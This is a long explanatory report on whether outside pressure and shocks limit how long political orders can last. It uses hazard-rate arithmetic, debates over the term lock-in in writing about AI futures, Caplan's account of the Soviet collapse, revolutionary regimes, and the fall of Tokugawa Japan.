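# Outside competition and shocks as limits on permanent political orders

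## What would it mean for a political order to become permanent?

A political order is a lasting pattern of institutions and values that can outlive particular rulers and dynasties. The usual examples of orders that lasted for centuries are imperial China and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers. Both ended after foreign powers had forced their way in, so many accounts blame those powers, while others blame internal decay. Since the early 2000s, the dispute has also interested philosophers and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI), who ask whether some future order might never end. Their answer depends partly on what ended the earlier orders, and on whether a government that had solved its domestic problems would still fall to a rival.

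### Rulers, regimes and orders

A polity is any organised political unit with a government of its own, such as a state, an empire or a city republic. Its regime is the set of formal and informal rules by which its rulers gain and keep power. One polity can pass through many regimes. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) catalogued more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities between 1789 and 2016, an average of nearly ten each. Where constitution and practice differ, they classify the regime by the practice. For example, if the constitution provides for multi-party elections but a group of officers installed the leader in a coup and keeps him in power, the officers' arrangement is the regime. A new leader therefore doesn't necessarily mean a new regime, since the same rules usually continue when an election changes the government.

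A political order can outlast both a ruler and a dynasty. The Wanli emperor of China's Ming dynasty died in 1620 and his dynasty lost the throne in 1644, but the imperial order continued under the Qing, the last dynasty, until the revolution of 1911. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood studied the emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that half of all reigns ended within about ten years. The Qing dynasty lasted about 267 years, and the office of emperor lasted more than two thousand.

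The lifespan of a "government" depends on what one counts. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) and Djuve and colleagues both define a regime by its basic rules, and they agree about the events, but they differ on which events end a regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime. Djuve and colleagues break the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, although the monarchy survived both. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Geddes, Wright and Frantz count 487 regimes and Djuve and colleagues count 925, so the average regime is roughly half as long in the second dataset.

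In this report, outside pressure means anything that actors beyond a polity's control do to weaken, change or end it, from invasion to the example of a richer neighbour. Djuve and colleagues instead use "outside forces" to mean forces outside the regime, including a country's own protesters and army. A shock is a sudden disturbance that the rulers did not choose, such as a war, a drought, an epidemic or a new technology. Some shocks, such as foreign attacks, are also outside pressure, but others, such as droughts, do not come from a rival.

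### What "lock-in" means

Writers on the far future usually say "lock-in" rather than "permanence," and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, uses it to mean that key facts about a society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the long-term future will turn out, and after which that uncertainty is significantly smaller, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. The study was published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Human extinction meets the definition. So does many independent groups setting off to settle space in different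 directions, so that nobody can ever again coordinate them all. Uncertainty is judged from the viewpoint of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer, not the people living through the event. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations, and only things like the weather remain a matter of chance to them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman preferred this wording to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". Ord's wording leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. An AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so, and it is hard to say whether Ord's condition holds in that case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their own wording fails to distinguish a rash decision to fix society in its present shape from the settled views of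 a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains willing to.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in the best he knows, but still finds the term awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that "lock-in" suggests a state from which nobody can escape, whereas in some of the most important scenarios rulers could change course at any time and simply don't. He thinks defining it as a state that persists with high probability works no better, because a loose reading of "persists" includes things nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition avoids both problems, but "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp boundary, so there is no clear line between lock-in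 and other cases of early events shaping later ones. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred and that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life.

Much of this is a disagreement about the word "lock-in", but it matters for political orders because lock-in can happen without any order surviving. MacAskill gives the example of a world in which either the United States or China becomes the sole dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The rules of government might then change drastically over the centuries, but it would still have mattered enormously which country came out on top. Karnofsky describes a future of unending military competition in which the most aggressive and hardest-working beings predictably end up with most of the galaxy. By the definition in *AGI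 and Lock-in*, the start of such a contest could be a lock-in event, though no government within it would be safe. A permanent order is a narrower concept because it requires that the institutions and values themselves very probably persist.

### The arithmetic of two causes

Saying that a political order will "very probably" last leaves open how probable that is and over how long. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a philosophical study of whether people today can predictably influence the distant future, defines persistence in a way that can be used in calculations. A state of the world is persistent if, while it holds, the probability per unit of time of leaving it is low. Statisticians call this probability a hazard rate. For a polity or regime, it is the chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then.

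Medical researchers use hazard rates to study survival, and the mathematics carries over. As Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, set out, the chance of surviving to a given time is the exponential of minus the hazard accumulated up to then. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, this becomes simple:

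chance of lasting *T* years = exp(−*h* × *T*)

mean life = 1/*h*

A constant hazard means that age makes no difference, so a polity in its fifth century is as likely to fall next year as one in its fifth year. There is evidence for this. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found that the lifespans of 168 empires, with a mean of 298 years, fit the exponential formula well, although his data treat Rome and Byzantium as one empire and every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. But in two other collections of past states, researchers whose summary appeared on the website Resilience found that the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate. A constant hazard is therefore a simplification, but a tolerable one for very long spans, because if the risk does level off, the level it reaches determines the chance of survival from then on.

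Now suppose that an order can end in two ways, through internal causes such as revolt or a disputed succession, or at the hands of outsiders. Over a short enough interval the chances of the two simply add:

total hazard = internal hazard + external hazard

If a political order faces an internal hazard of 1 in 300 a year and an external one of 1 in 500, the total hazard is 8 in 1,500, or 1 in 187.5, and its mean life is about 188 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Ciliberti's 298 years, for instance, is a mean over endings of every kind, not just internal ones. The table shows the effect of making one or both hazards a hundred times smaller.

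| Change | Internal hazard per year | External hazard per year | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 300 | 1 in 500 | about 188 years | 0.5% |
| Internal hazard falls a hundredfold | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 500 | about 490 years | 13% |
| External hazard falls a hundredfold | 1 in 300 | 1 in 50,000 | about 298 years | 3.5% |
| Both fall a hundredfold | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 18,750 years | 95% |

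Nearly eliminating the internal causes of collapse raises a political order's mean lifespan from 188 years to only about 490, because the external hazard then sets the limit. Eliminating internal causes entirely would raise it to 500.

The same calculation affects how one should read history. Outsiders account for 37.5% of endings in the first row and more than 98% in the second, though they are equally dangerous in both. A government that is unusually good at preventing revolt will tend to last long and then fall to foreigners, because little else is likely to bring it down. A long-lived order's fall to foreigners is therefore weak evidence that its outside enemies were unusually strong.

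Permanence would require a much lower hazard. A mean life of a million years needs a total hazard of one in a million per year, so even with no internal hazard, the external hazard would have to fall from 1 in 500 by a factor of 2,000. An order with that mean life would still have only about a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of lasting a million years. For a 90% chance, the total hazard would have to be about one in 9.5 million per year.

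Adding the two rates does not require the causes to be independent, since endings can always be sorted by cause. The step from the first row of the table to the second does require it, because it holds the external hazard fixed while the internal one shrinks. Beyersmann and colleagues warn against this step in medicine. The rate at which diabetic patients die of heart disease, when some die of other causes, does not show how they would fare if heart disease were the only cause of death.

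The assumption that internal and external hazards are independent probably fits polities less well than the equivalent assumption fits patients. If revolts drain a treasury and invite invasion, then ending the revolts also lowers the external hazard, and 490 years is too low. If fear of a neighbour keeps officials honest, removing the neighbour may raise the internal hazard. Some endings can't be classified as either internal or external. Iranians carried out Iran's 1953 coup with the backing of the American CIA, and scholars still disagree about how much the backing mattered. The histories of Tokugawa Japan and imperial China, discussed later, challenge the independence assumption more than any of these examples.

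The risk that outside forces will end a political order has drawn attention lately because of the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove most of the internal causes of an order's end. How long an order lasts would then depend on the outside risk. Karnofsky thinks technology could largely do away with the ageing and death of leaders, the turnover of generations, the limits on what a government can monitor, and natural disasters. He thinks competition between societies would be much harder to remove, because a government in complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

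### World monopoly and stable balance

Two conditions might bring the external hazard close to zero. One is a world monopoly, in which a single state, alliance, world government or AI-run institution can defeat every other actor. The nearest term in the literature is "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The standard is stricter than military superiority over foreigners because it includes internal threats, so a world ruler whose own guards could overthrow him would not meet it. A government of the whole Earth would also fall short if independent space colonies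 were within reach. Bostrom claimed only that a singleton might be perpetually stable.

The other condition is a stable balance, in which several powers survive side by side because none can gain by attacking another. Deterrence can produce one if each power can inflict losses on an attacker that outweigh the attacker's gains. So can defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill thinks that a defence-dominant balance could last indefinitely if defence keeps its advantage up to and beyond technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no important technology remains to be invented. The limit on hazards is stricter than under a monopoly, because each power faces a separate hazard from every rival capable of destroying it, and these hazards add. With ten such rivals, keeping the total to one in a million a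 year means that the hazard from each can average only one in ten million.

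## How does pressure from outside break or change a regime?

A single figure for the external hazard, such as 1 in 500 a year, combines very different events. A foreign army can remove a government within weeks, whereas a neighbour's prosperity may influence the government's own officials for decades before anything visible happens. Outside pressure can act in at least five ways: conquest, the cost of military rivalry, forced imitation, aid to domestic opponents, and the demonstration effect, in which people lose belief in their own system because they see outsiders living better under another.

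### The five routes

In a conquest, a stronger army destroys the regime's forces and installs new rulers, as armies from the steppe frontier did to several Chinese dynasties. Nazi Germany is a modern case. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator. Only military defeat removed him, less than thirteen years after he took power. But Germany's risk of defeat from outside was high largely because Hitler had started the war, although his generals had favoured a less aggressive policy.

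A rival can also bring a regime down without occupying its territory, because keeping up with it costs money. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced how this happens in "agrarian bureaucracies", where a partly bureaucratic state and a landed upper class control the peasants together, in her 1976 article *France, Russia, China*, which she expanded into the book *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). Competition with more modern countries forces the state to find more revenue. Peasants can pay only so much, and the landowners, whose local authority the state relies on, obstruct reforms that would tax them. If the state can't raise the money, or fights a war it can't sustain, its army and administration break down. Peasants had grievances all along, but now nobody can suppress their revolts.

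France is the standard example of fiscal pressure breaking a regime. The crown ran up debts in its wars with Britain, could not make the privileged orders pay more tax, and in 1789 lost control of the assembly it had called to solve the problem. Rural violence then pushed the nobles to renounce their tax immunities and seigneurial dues, according to a review of Skocpol's book in The New York Review of Books.

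Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition leads states to copy the military innovations of the most capable power, because those that don't are exposed to danger. He also argued that socialisation leads states to follow one another's customs. The Bolsheviks, for instance, scorned diplomacy at first but were practising it within a few years. Sometimes a state copies its rival only after a defeat. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, its ministers abolished serfdom and opened the officer corps to commoners, and the monarchy lasted until 1918. Imitation need not extend to the form of government, though. Stalin's government tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, without adopting anything like American elections. Waltz's theory concerns how states behave towards one another, so it gives little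 reason to expect one kind of regime to spread.

Foreign powers can also arm, finance or shelter a government's domestic opponents. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), describes three revolutionary governments that survived such attempts. British, French, Japanese and American forces backed the White armies against the Bolsheviks, the United States backed the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961, and Rhodesia and South Africa supported a large insurgency in Mozambique. The coup in Iran succeeded, perhaps because the foreigners had army officers to work with there. Revolutionary governments usually build new armies under their own commanders, which leaves outside sponsors fewer such officers to recruit.

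A country can put pressure on a regime without any hostile intent, because the regime's people can see how others live (the demonstration effect). East Germans could watch West German television, and thousands of them left through Hungary in 1989 after it opened its border with Austria. However, what a dictatorship's own officials believe matters more to it than ordinary people's wish to leave, and Caplan's argument is about those officials' beliefs.

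### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan's argument concerns totalitarian regimes, which he defines as those that try to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy and the media. An authoritarian regime, by contrast, may want little more than to stay in power. He argues that popular misery did not threaten the main totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao were secure while their policies starved millions, and both ruled until they died. Their regimes came into danger under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives.

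Caplan thinks the main reason for this change of heart was that richer and freer countries existed. The regimes restricted contact with foreigners, but news leaked in, and senior officials were the people most likely to see the outside world for themselves. A government could keep such knowledge from its future leaders by isolating the country, as Communist Albania did and North Korea does. But an isolated country can't borrow foreign ideas, and totalitarian regimes are poor at producing their own. For example, if its economy grew by 1% a year and an initially equal rival's grew by 3%, the rival's would be about four times as large after 70 years and about nineteen times as large after 150. Eventually foreigners could remove the government at little risk to themselves. Isolation might therefore preserve a regime for a few generations, but Caplan does not think it could work for ever while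 freer neighbours remain.

Opening a country exposes the rulers' heirs to demoralising comparisons, which raises the chance that a successor will dismantle the regime. If the rulers close the country instead, it may fall dangerously behind, and a foreign army becomes more likely to end the regime eventually. That risk grows as the country falls further behind, so a calculation that assumes a constant hazard rate will make a closed regime look safer than it is. When a successor dismantles a regime, the cause looks internal even if a foreign example changed his mind.

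Caplan believes the dilemma would disappear if no freer society were left for comparison, which is why he fears world government. He thinks authoritarian regimes face only a mild form of it, since many provide reasonable prosperity and can safely allow enough foreign contact to keep up.

### Why the Soviet Union fell

The Soviet Union is Caplan's main case. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. The colleagues who later removed him silenced public discussion of the party's past but didn't bring back mass killing. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of Stalin's time became harder to find, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate liberalisation got out of control. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved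 in 1991. Caplan thinks the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners for leader.

The regime's security during the famines is good evidence that poverty alone did not bring it down, but much weaker evidence that foreign comparisons did. Caplan asserts that officials at the highest levels lost faith, but he cites no testimony from them. Gorbachev gave some in his *Memoirs*, where he recalled that travelling in Western Europe in the 1970s had shaken his belief in the superiority of socialist democracy. The economist Barkley Rosser, replying to a post of Caplan's on the economics website Econlib (2009), noted that the KGB was the main force pushing for reform when Gorbachev was chosen. As the intelligence service, it presumably knew more than most about life abroad.

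But leaders can watch a richer rival for a long time without drawing the conclusion Caplan expects. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance* (Trachtenberg, 2018) summarises a common view that the Soviets had reason to be confident in their economy until about 1975. It quotes the historian Christopher Andrew, who held that ideology then kept Brezhnev and his colleagues from understanding that a command economy could not compete.

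Caplan also offers an explanation that does not depend on a foreign example. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of Orwell's *1984*, one contributor suggested that a ruthless founder eliminates everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so his successor is bound to be milder. Caplan added that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, whereas established regimes attract slightly squeamish, risk-averse opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He thinks Gorbachev mostly fits this description and did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved his position. If this is the main explanation, a totalitarian state with no rivals would soften too, which would undercut Caplan's claim that removing the outside world removes the problem.

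Many American conservatives credit Ronald Reagan's arms build-up with the Soviet collapse, which would make the collapse a case of ruinous military rivalry. The historian Sarah Paine described this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but said the evident good cheer between the Reagans and the Gorbachevs suggests something is wrong with it. Caplan rejects it outright, writing in the Econlib post that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, communism "could have lasted forever". That is a problem for his own dilemma, because if nuclear weapons are enough to keep invaders out, a regime can fall far behind its neighbours and survive, and isolation can work for much longer than a few generations.

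Other accounts emphasize domestic politics. Guriev's *Gorbachev vs. Deng* reviews the historian Chris Miller's argument that Gorbachev studied China's reforms, understood them well and tried to apply them to farms and factories, but that the agricultural and industrial lobbies blocked him. The blurb of Stephen Cohen's *Soviet Fates and Lost Alternatives* describes the Soviet Union as reformable and its breakup as avoidable. Caplan also thinks the breakup was avoidable, but through a successful crackdown rather than reform.

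The demonstration effect can't fully explain the Soviet collapse. The West was richer throughout the Soviet Union's 74 years, so the contrast doesn't explain why it collapsed when it did. Communists in China, Cuba and Vietnam saw the same contrast and kept power. More plausibly, comparison with the West gave some Soviet leaders reasons to reform, and the reforms then failed under leaders who would not shoot enough people to stay in office. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's study of lock-in, describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. On Caplan's reading, the Soviet Union of 1985 was close to being such an institution.

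### Threats that strengthen a regime

Military rivalry also built many of the states it later strained. The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to racketeers who sold protection from dangers they had partly created. Rulers needed money and soldiers to fight their neighbours, so they disarmed rivals at home and set up tax offices, armies and courts, which remained when the fighting stopped. Tilly called his arguments tentative and drew them from a few hundred years of European history. Revolutionary France fits them well. War debts had helped destroy the monarchy, yet the Jacobins, the radicals who took over a few years later, began to build a stronger central state under the pressure of another foreign war.

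Levitsky and Way make a similar argument about modern dictatorships that came out of social revolutions, which they define as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with the collapse of the state and a rapid transformation of society. Starting from a list of 355 autocracies, they found twenty such regimes since 1900. Typically, the new rulers attack powerful interests at home and abroad, and their enemies respond with force, often with foreign backing. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or external war. If the government survives, the war leaves it with a ruling elite that regards defection as treason, an army and police loyal to the party, and no strong rival organisations.

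The table gives the dates of ten of the twenty, with the path that Levitsky and Way's account implies for each. "Accommodation" means that the rulers dropped most of their radical measures to avoid a violent reaction.

| Regime | In power | Length by 2022 | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 years | Attacked, survived |
| Vietnam | 1954– | 68 years | Attacked, survived |
| Cuba | 1959– | 63 years | Attacked, survived |
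| Iran | 1979– | 43 years | Attacked, survived |
| Algeria | 1962– | 60 years | Accommodation |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1974–1999 | 25 years | Accommodation |
| Bolivia | 1952–1964 | 12 years | Accommodation |
| Afghanistan (Taliban) | 1996–2001 | 5 years | Attacked, destroyed |
| Cambodia (Khmer Rouge) | 1975–1979 | 4 years | Attacked, destroyed |
| Hungary | 1919 | 4 months | Attacked, destroyed |

Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives the average lifespan of revolutionary autocracies as nearly 40 years, against 15 for others. Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted longest, at 85 years, and China's was 73 years old in 2022. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, is the statistical study behind Levitsky and Way's book and covers 1900 to 2015. In its data, 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, against 19%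 of the rest. If the risk of breakdown is constant over time, about 1 in 88 revolutionary regimes would break down each year, compared with 1 in 18 others. This agrees with Levitsky and Way's finding that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the annual rate of others, though even the lower rate is far from permanence.

The 71% figure appears to leave out the revolutionary governments of Finland and Hungary, which fell within months. Adding them to the book's list of dates lowers the share to about 64%. Romanian troops with Allied backing destroyed the Hungarian government, so the figure omits one of the cases in which outside pressure worked best.

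Regimes that began in revolution tend to last longer, even after allowing for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime. It is unclear from the data how much of this is due to foreign threats, because revolutions also destroy the old army and elite. Comparing the regimes that were attacked with the accommodating ones would help, but there are only three accommodating regimes, and one of them, Algeria's, has lasted sixty years.

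The Soviet Union had every advantage on Levitsky and Way's list and still fell, 46 years after the last invader had been driven out. George Anderson, reviewing their book, writes that Gorbachev's reforms unintentionally removed the party's supports. The Soviet elite had learned in war to unite against an attacker, but this helped little when the party's own leader was changing the system.

### What decides the direction

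The tsar's regime fell in 1917, during a war with Germany, but Stalin's regime survived the more devastating German invasion of 1941. It survived even though Stalin had ignored warnings of the attack and dismantled fortifications, and he later admitted that any other government would have collapsed after such losses. Levitsky and Way attribute the difference to what the revolution had built. Better industry and help from powerful allies must also have mattered.

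Skocpol stresses the size of the pressure relative to a state's capacity to respond. The tsar's government had been adapting with some success. It had financed heavy industry since the 1890s, growth continued after it reduced its direct role in 1904, and it introduced land reforms after the failed revolution of 1905. She thinks Russia might have followed Germany's path to industrialisation under bureaucratic guidance if it had been able to stay out of the First World War, but the war came before the reforms had taken full effect. Hungary's revolutionaries had even less time, only four months, while the early Soviet government had about twenty years between its civil war and the German invasion.

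Having time to adapt is of little use, however, if adapting means giving up what the regime exists to protect. Prussia's reformers could abolish serfdom because the landowners on whom the monarchy relied kept their local power and even gained land. French nobles stood to lose their tax privileges and resisted until it was too late. A totalitarian party stands to lose its ideology. Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China after Mao's death returned farming in practice to private hands and greatly reduced the role of Maoism in daily life. Caplan describes the result as a change from totalitarian to authoritarian rule. An authoritarian government can make such changes more easily because it has fewer principles to give up.

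A state can outlast its founders' values. China kept its territory and its ruling party, but Mao's programme for remaking human nature ended within a few years of his death. Competition tends to favour rulers who will trade their principles for power, so a state's age is weak evidence that it still pursues its founders' aims. A movement can also keep its values after losing control of a state. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001, and the movement retook Afghanistan in 2021 with much of its original programme intact.

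## Did outside pressure end Tokugawa Japan?

The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. After a rebellion in 1637–38 they faced no serious armed challenge for more than two centuries. In July 1853 four American warships arrived to demand a treaty, and less than fifteen years later the shogunate was gone. Japanese armies, many of them carrying imported rifles, overthrew the shogun at the end of a long quarrel about how to deal with foreigners, though no foreign power tried to overthrow him.

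### How the shoguns kept the peace

Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the line, won control of Japan at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, but he left many of his rivals in place. Totman (2007) explains in *Japan and the World, 1450–1770* that Ieyasu recognised their authority over their own lands in return for nominal submission. Cullen (2003), in *A History of Japan, 1582–1941*, calls the result a political compromise. The shogun controlled foreign policy, while the lords governed their own domains and paid him no regular tax. Historians usually count 260 to 280 domains, many of them too small to matter. The shogun relied on one or two dozen modest domains whose lords were old followers of his family, and he had to avoid provoking the large domains of the south and west, which had been independent before 1600. Two of these large domains, Satsuma and Choshu, had been on the losing side at Sekigahara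 and brought down the shogunate in the 1860s.

From 1635, each lord had to spend alternate years in Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, and keep his wife and heir there permanently. The families were in effect hostages, and maintaining two households and travelling between them in grand processions used up money that could have paid for an army. Guards on the roads to Edo searched for guns being brought into the city and women leaving it. Status rules separated the samurai, roughly 6% of the population, from peasants and townspeople. Most samurai lived on stipends from their lords, so few had land to support a rebellion.

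The shoguns also controlled contact with foreigners. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese to go abroad without permission and expelled the Portuguese. They confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki, let the lord of Tsushima trade with Korea and the lord of Matsumae trade with the north, and tolerated a limited Chinese trade that Satsuma ran through the Ryukyu Islands. Totman therefore rejects the popular idea of a "closed country", a term that officials took up only around 1801. He thinks the main purpose of these controls was domestic, because a lord with his own foreign trade might have gained modern weapons, money and allies. Cullen agrees, and adds that the compromise of 1600 could become permanent only if the foreign threat faded, which it did. European traders turned towards India, the new rulers of China did not attack, and apart from the few ships that visited Nagasaki, the Japanese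 recorded Western vessels off their coasts only three times between 1700 and 1792. The shoguns' security at home thus depended partly on foreigners having little interest in Japan.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Control of firearms is the best-known part of this system, largely because of Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) he argued that the Japanese, who had some of the world's best guns in the late sixteenth century, abandoned them after 1637 and went back to swords for more than two hundred years. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation quotes his hope that this might serve as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Jared Diamond used the story in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) as a lesson about isolation. In his view Japan could drop a powerful technology because it had no close rivals, whereas a European ruler who did so would soon have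 lost his throne to a neighbour.

Specialists reject Perrin's account. Japanese historians have argued against it since the 1980s and have found guns throughout the countryside (Enomoto 2018). Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and samurai had only 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops, under licences that their own village leaders helped to enforce. One estimate puts the number in circulation across Japan at 150,000 to 200,000. Peasants who rose against their lords fired guns as signals and rarely at people, and the lords seldom fired on protesters, which Enomoto describes as an informal agreement. Samurai kept their guns too, and *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026) describes how they turned them into emblems of rank.

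Diamond's point about competition still holds in a weaker form. The Japanese did not give up guns, but for two centuries they had no strong reason to improve them, while European armies kept improving theirs. The shogunate restricted gunsmiths to approved orders, and output in Sakai, one of the main gunmaking centres, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to a few hundred a year or fewer by about 1700. A Dutch captain gave a shogun a flintlock in 1721, but Japanese soldiers kept using matchlocks, which had been the best weapon available in the 1570s.

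### From Perry's arrival to the fall of the shogunate

Foreign ships began to appear more often around 1800. In 1825, after British crews had caused trouble in Nagasaki and along the coast, the shogunate ordered local officials to fire on any Western ship they saw. The order, reproduced in *Foreign Crisis and the Meiji Restoration* (University of Texas at Austin), allowed them to fire even if the ship might be Dutch. Cullen stresses that the government was alert. It set up a translation bureau in 1811, softened the expulsion order in 1842 when it saw the risk of provoking a war, and had some understanding of Western strength by 1850.

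Commodore Matthew Perry, the American commander, threatened to bombard Edo unless Japan signed a treaty. The shogun's chief minister, Abe Masahiro, asked the lords for their opinions, which gave them a voice in foreign policy that earlier shoguns had denied them. The treaty of 1854 let American ships call at two ports for supplies. Bytheway and Chaiklin (2016), in *Reconsidering the Yokohama "Gold Rush" of 1859*, consider it innocuous and blame the commercial treaties that followed. The American consul Townsend Harris negotiated the first of these in 1858. It opened more ports to trade and let foreigners be tried by their own consuls. Four European powers soon obtained similar terms.

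Before signing the treaty, the shogunate asked Emperor Komei for his consent. The emperors in Kyoto had not governed for centuries, though in theory they appointed the shogun, and officials expected the request to be a formality. Komei refused, but a new chief minister, Ii Naosuke, let the treaty go ahead anyway. Ii also settled a bitter dispute over who should succeed the ailing shogun by installing a boy, Iemochi, instead of Tokugawa Yoshinobu, the candidate of several powerful lords. He then imprisoned, exiled or executed his critics, and in March 1860 samurai assassinated him outside Edo castle. Cullen thinks the treaties alone might not have divided the country so deeply, since many lords accepted that signing would buy time to arm. He attributes much of the division to the succession dispute, which had nothing to do with foreigners.

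When Yokohama opened to trade in July 1859, the new treaties also upset the currency. The ichibu, a Japanese silver coin, was worth far more in gold at home than its silver would fetch abroad. BullionStar, a precious-metals dealer, explains how this led to a rush for gold. At the earlier exchange rate, four Mexican silver dollars bought four ichibu, which bought one gold koban. The koban held about 6.3 grams of gold, worth roughly four dollars abroad, so there was no profit. The 1858 treaty let foreigners exchange coins weight for weight, at three ichibu to the dollar. Four dollars now bought twelve ichibu, which bought three koban, worth about twelve dollars abroad.

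Foreign traders exported gold for about six months, until the shogunate issued new koban with roughly a third as much gold. Nobody knows how much gold left the country. Takahashi's *The Economics of Gold Coin Outflow in 1860s* (2020) traces the estimates back to an 1890 figure of 20 million ryo (the unit of account, equal to one koban). Later estimates are much lower. The lasting harm came from the lighter coins, which raised prices by greatly increasing the money in circulation. Export demand and military stockpiling pushed prices up further, and rice riots broke out in Osaka and Edo in 1866.

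In 1862 the shogunate cut the lords' compulsory stays in Edo to about a hundred days every three years so that they could spend more on coastal defence. It also let their families go home. Because of the foreign threat, the shogun's own ministers had dismantled one of their main safeguards against rebellion. Totman's *Collapse of the Tokugawa Bakufu* (1980), the standard account in English of the shogunate's last years, begins in 1862.

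Opponents of the treaties gathered in Kyoto under the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians". In 1863 the shogun travelled there, the first shogun to visit since 1634, and the court pressured him into agreeing to a date in June for expelling the foreigners. Few lords took the date seriously, but Choshu fired on ships passing through the Strait of Shimonoseki. That August a British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, Satsuma's capital, because Satsuma samurai had killed a British merchant the year before. Fire destroyed much of the town. In September 1864 warships from four Western countries silenced Choshu's guns. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners by force and began buying foreign weapons and ships.

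Satsuma and Choshu were still enemies at this point. Satsuma troops had helped drive Choshu's men out of Kyoto in 1863 and again in August 1864, when they tried to fight their way back. The shogunate then sent an army against Choshu, which submitted without a battle. But early in 1865 militias of samurai and commoners seized control of the domain and began preparing for another war. The shogunate had asked foreign merchants not to sell Choshu arms, so Choshu bought them in Satsuma's name. The Scottish merchant Thomas Glover supplied about 7,000 guns through Nagasaki. In March 1866 the two domains made a secret pact.

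That summer the shogunate and its allies sent more than 100,000 men against about 4,000 from Choshu, and lost. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, quotes a samurai from another domain who watched Choshu's riflemen scatter, take cover and show their faces only to fire or crawl forward, without a single spear among them. Hoya also gives the results of a British test of the period's smoothbore muskets and Minié rifles, in which twenty men each fired ten shots at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide.

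| Distance | Hits with muskets (of 200) | Hits with Minié rifles (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yards | 149 | 189 |
| 200 yards | 85 | 160 |
| 300 yards | 32 | 110 |
| 400 yards | 9 | 105 |

The shogunate had been modernising as well. It had planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets in 1855, and between 1862 and 1867 it reorganised its own troops into rifle units and began to conscript commoners. But most of the army it sent against Choshu came from allied domains, many of which were poorly armed and had little interest in winning.

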